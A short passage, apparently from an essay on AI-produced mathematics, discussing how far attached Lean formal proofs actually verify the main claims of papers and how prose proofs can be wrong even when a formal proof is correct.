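For about one in eight of these theorems, Lean has not checked the paper's main claim, though a reader who sees Lean code attached will probably assume it has. For many of the others, nobody had confirmed by mid-November that the formal statement matched the paper. Buzzard complained that people hadn't done these checks systematically, but he had no reason to expect them to fail.

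Both points can be right, and how to treat a paper depends on what its Lean code covers. If the code compiles without placeholders and an expert has confirmed that it states the same theorem as the paper, the theorem is proved. If the code covers only a corollary, the main theorem still depends on the prose proof, and if there is no code, every result does.

A prose proof can be wrong even when a correct formal proof establishes the same statement, because the formal proof may take another route or repair a step that the written version gets wrong. This seems to be fairly common. In the Ramanujan Challenge, 25 submissions to the main problems had correct Lean proofs. The published percentages imply that reviewers judged the accompanying prose proof incomplete or wrong in about 11 of them.

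Such a mismatch matters to anyone who wants to understand the argument or reuse part of it, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The two dependent papers in OpenAI's release used the first paper's construction, so a formal proof of the first paper's main theorem would have checked what they relied on only if the proof had included that construction.
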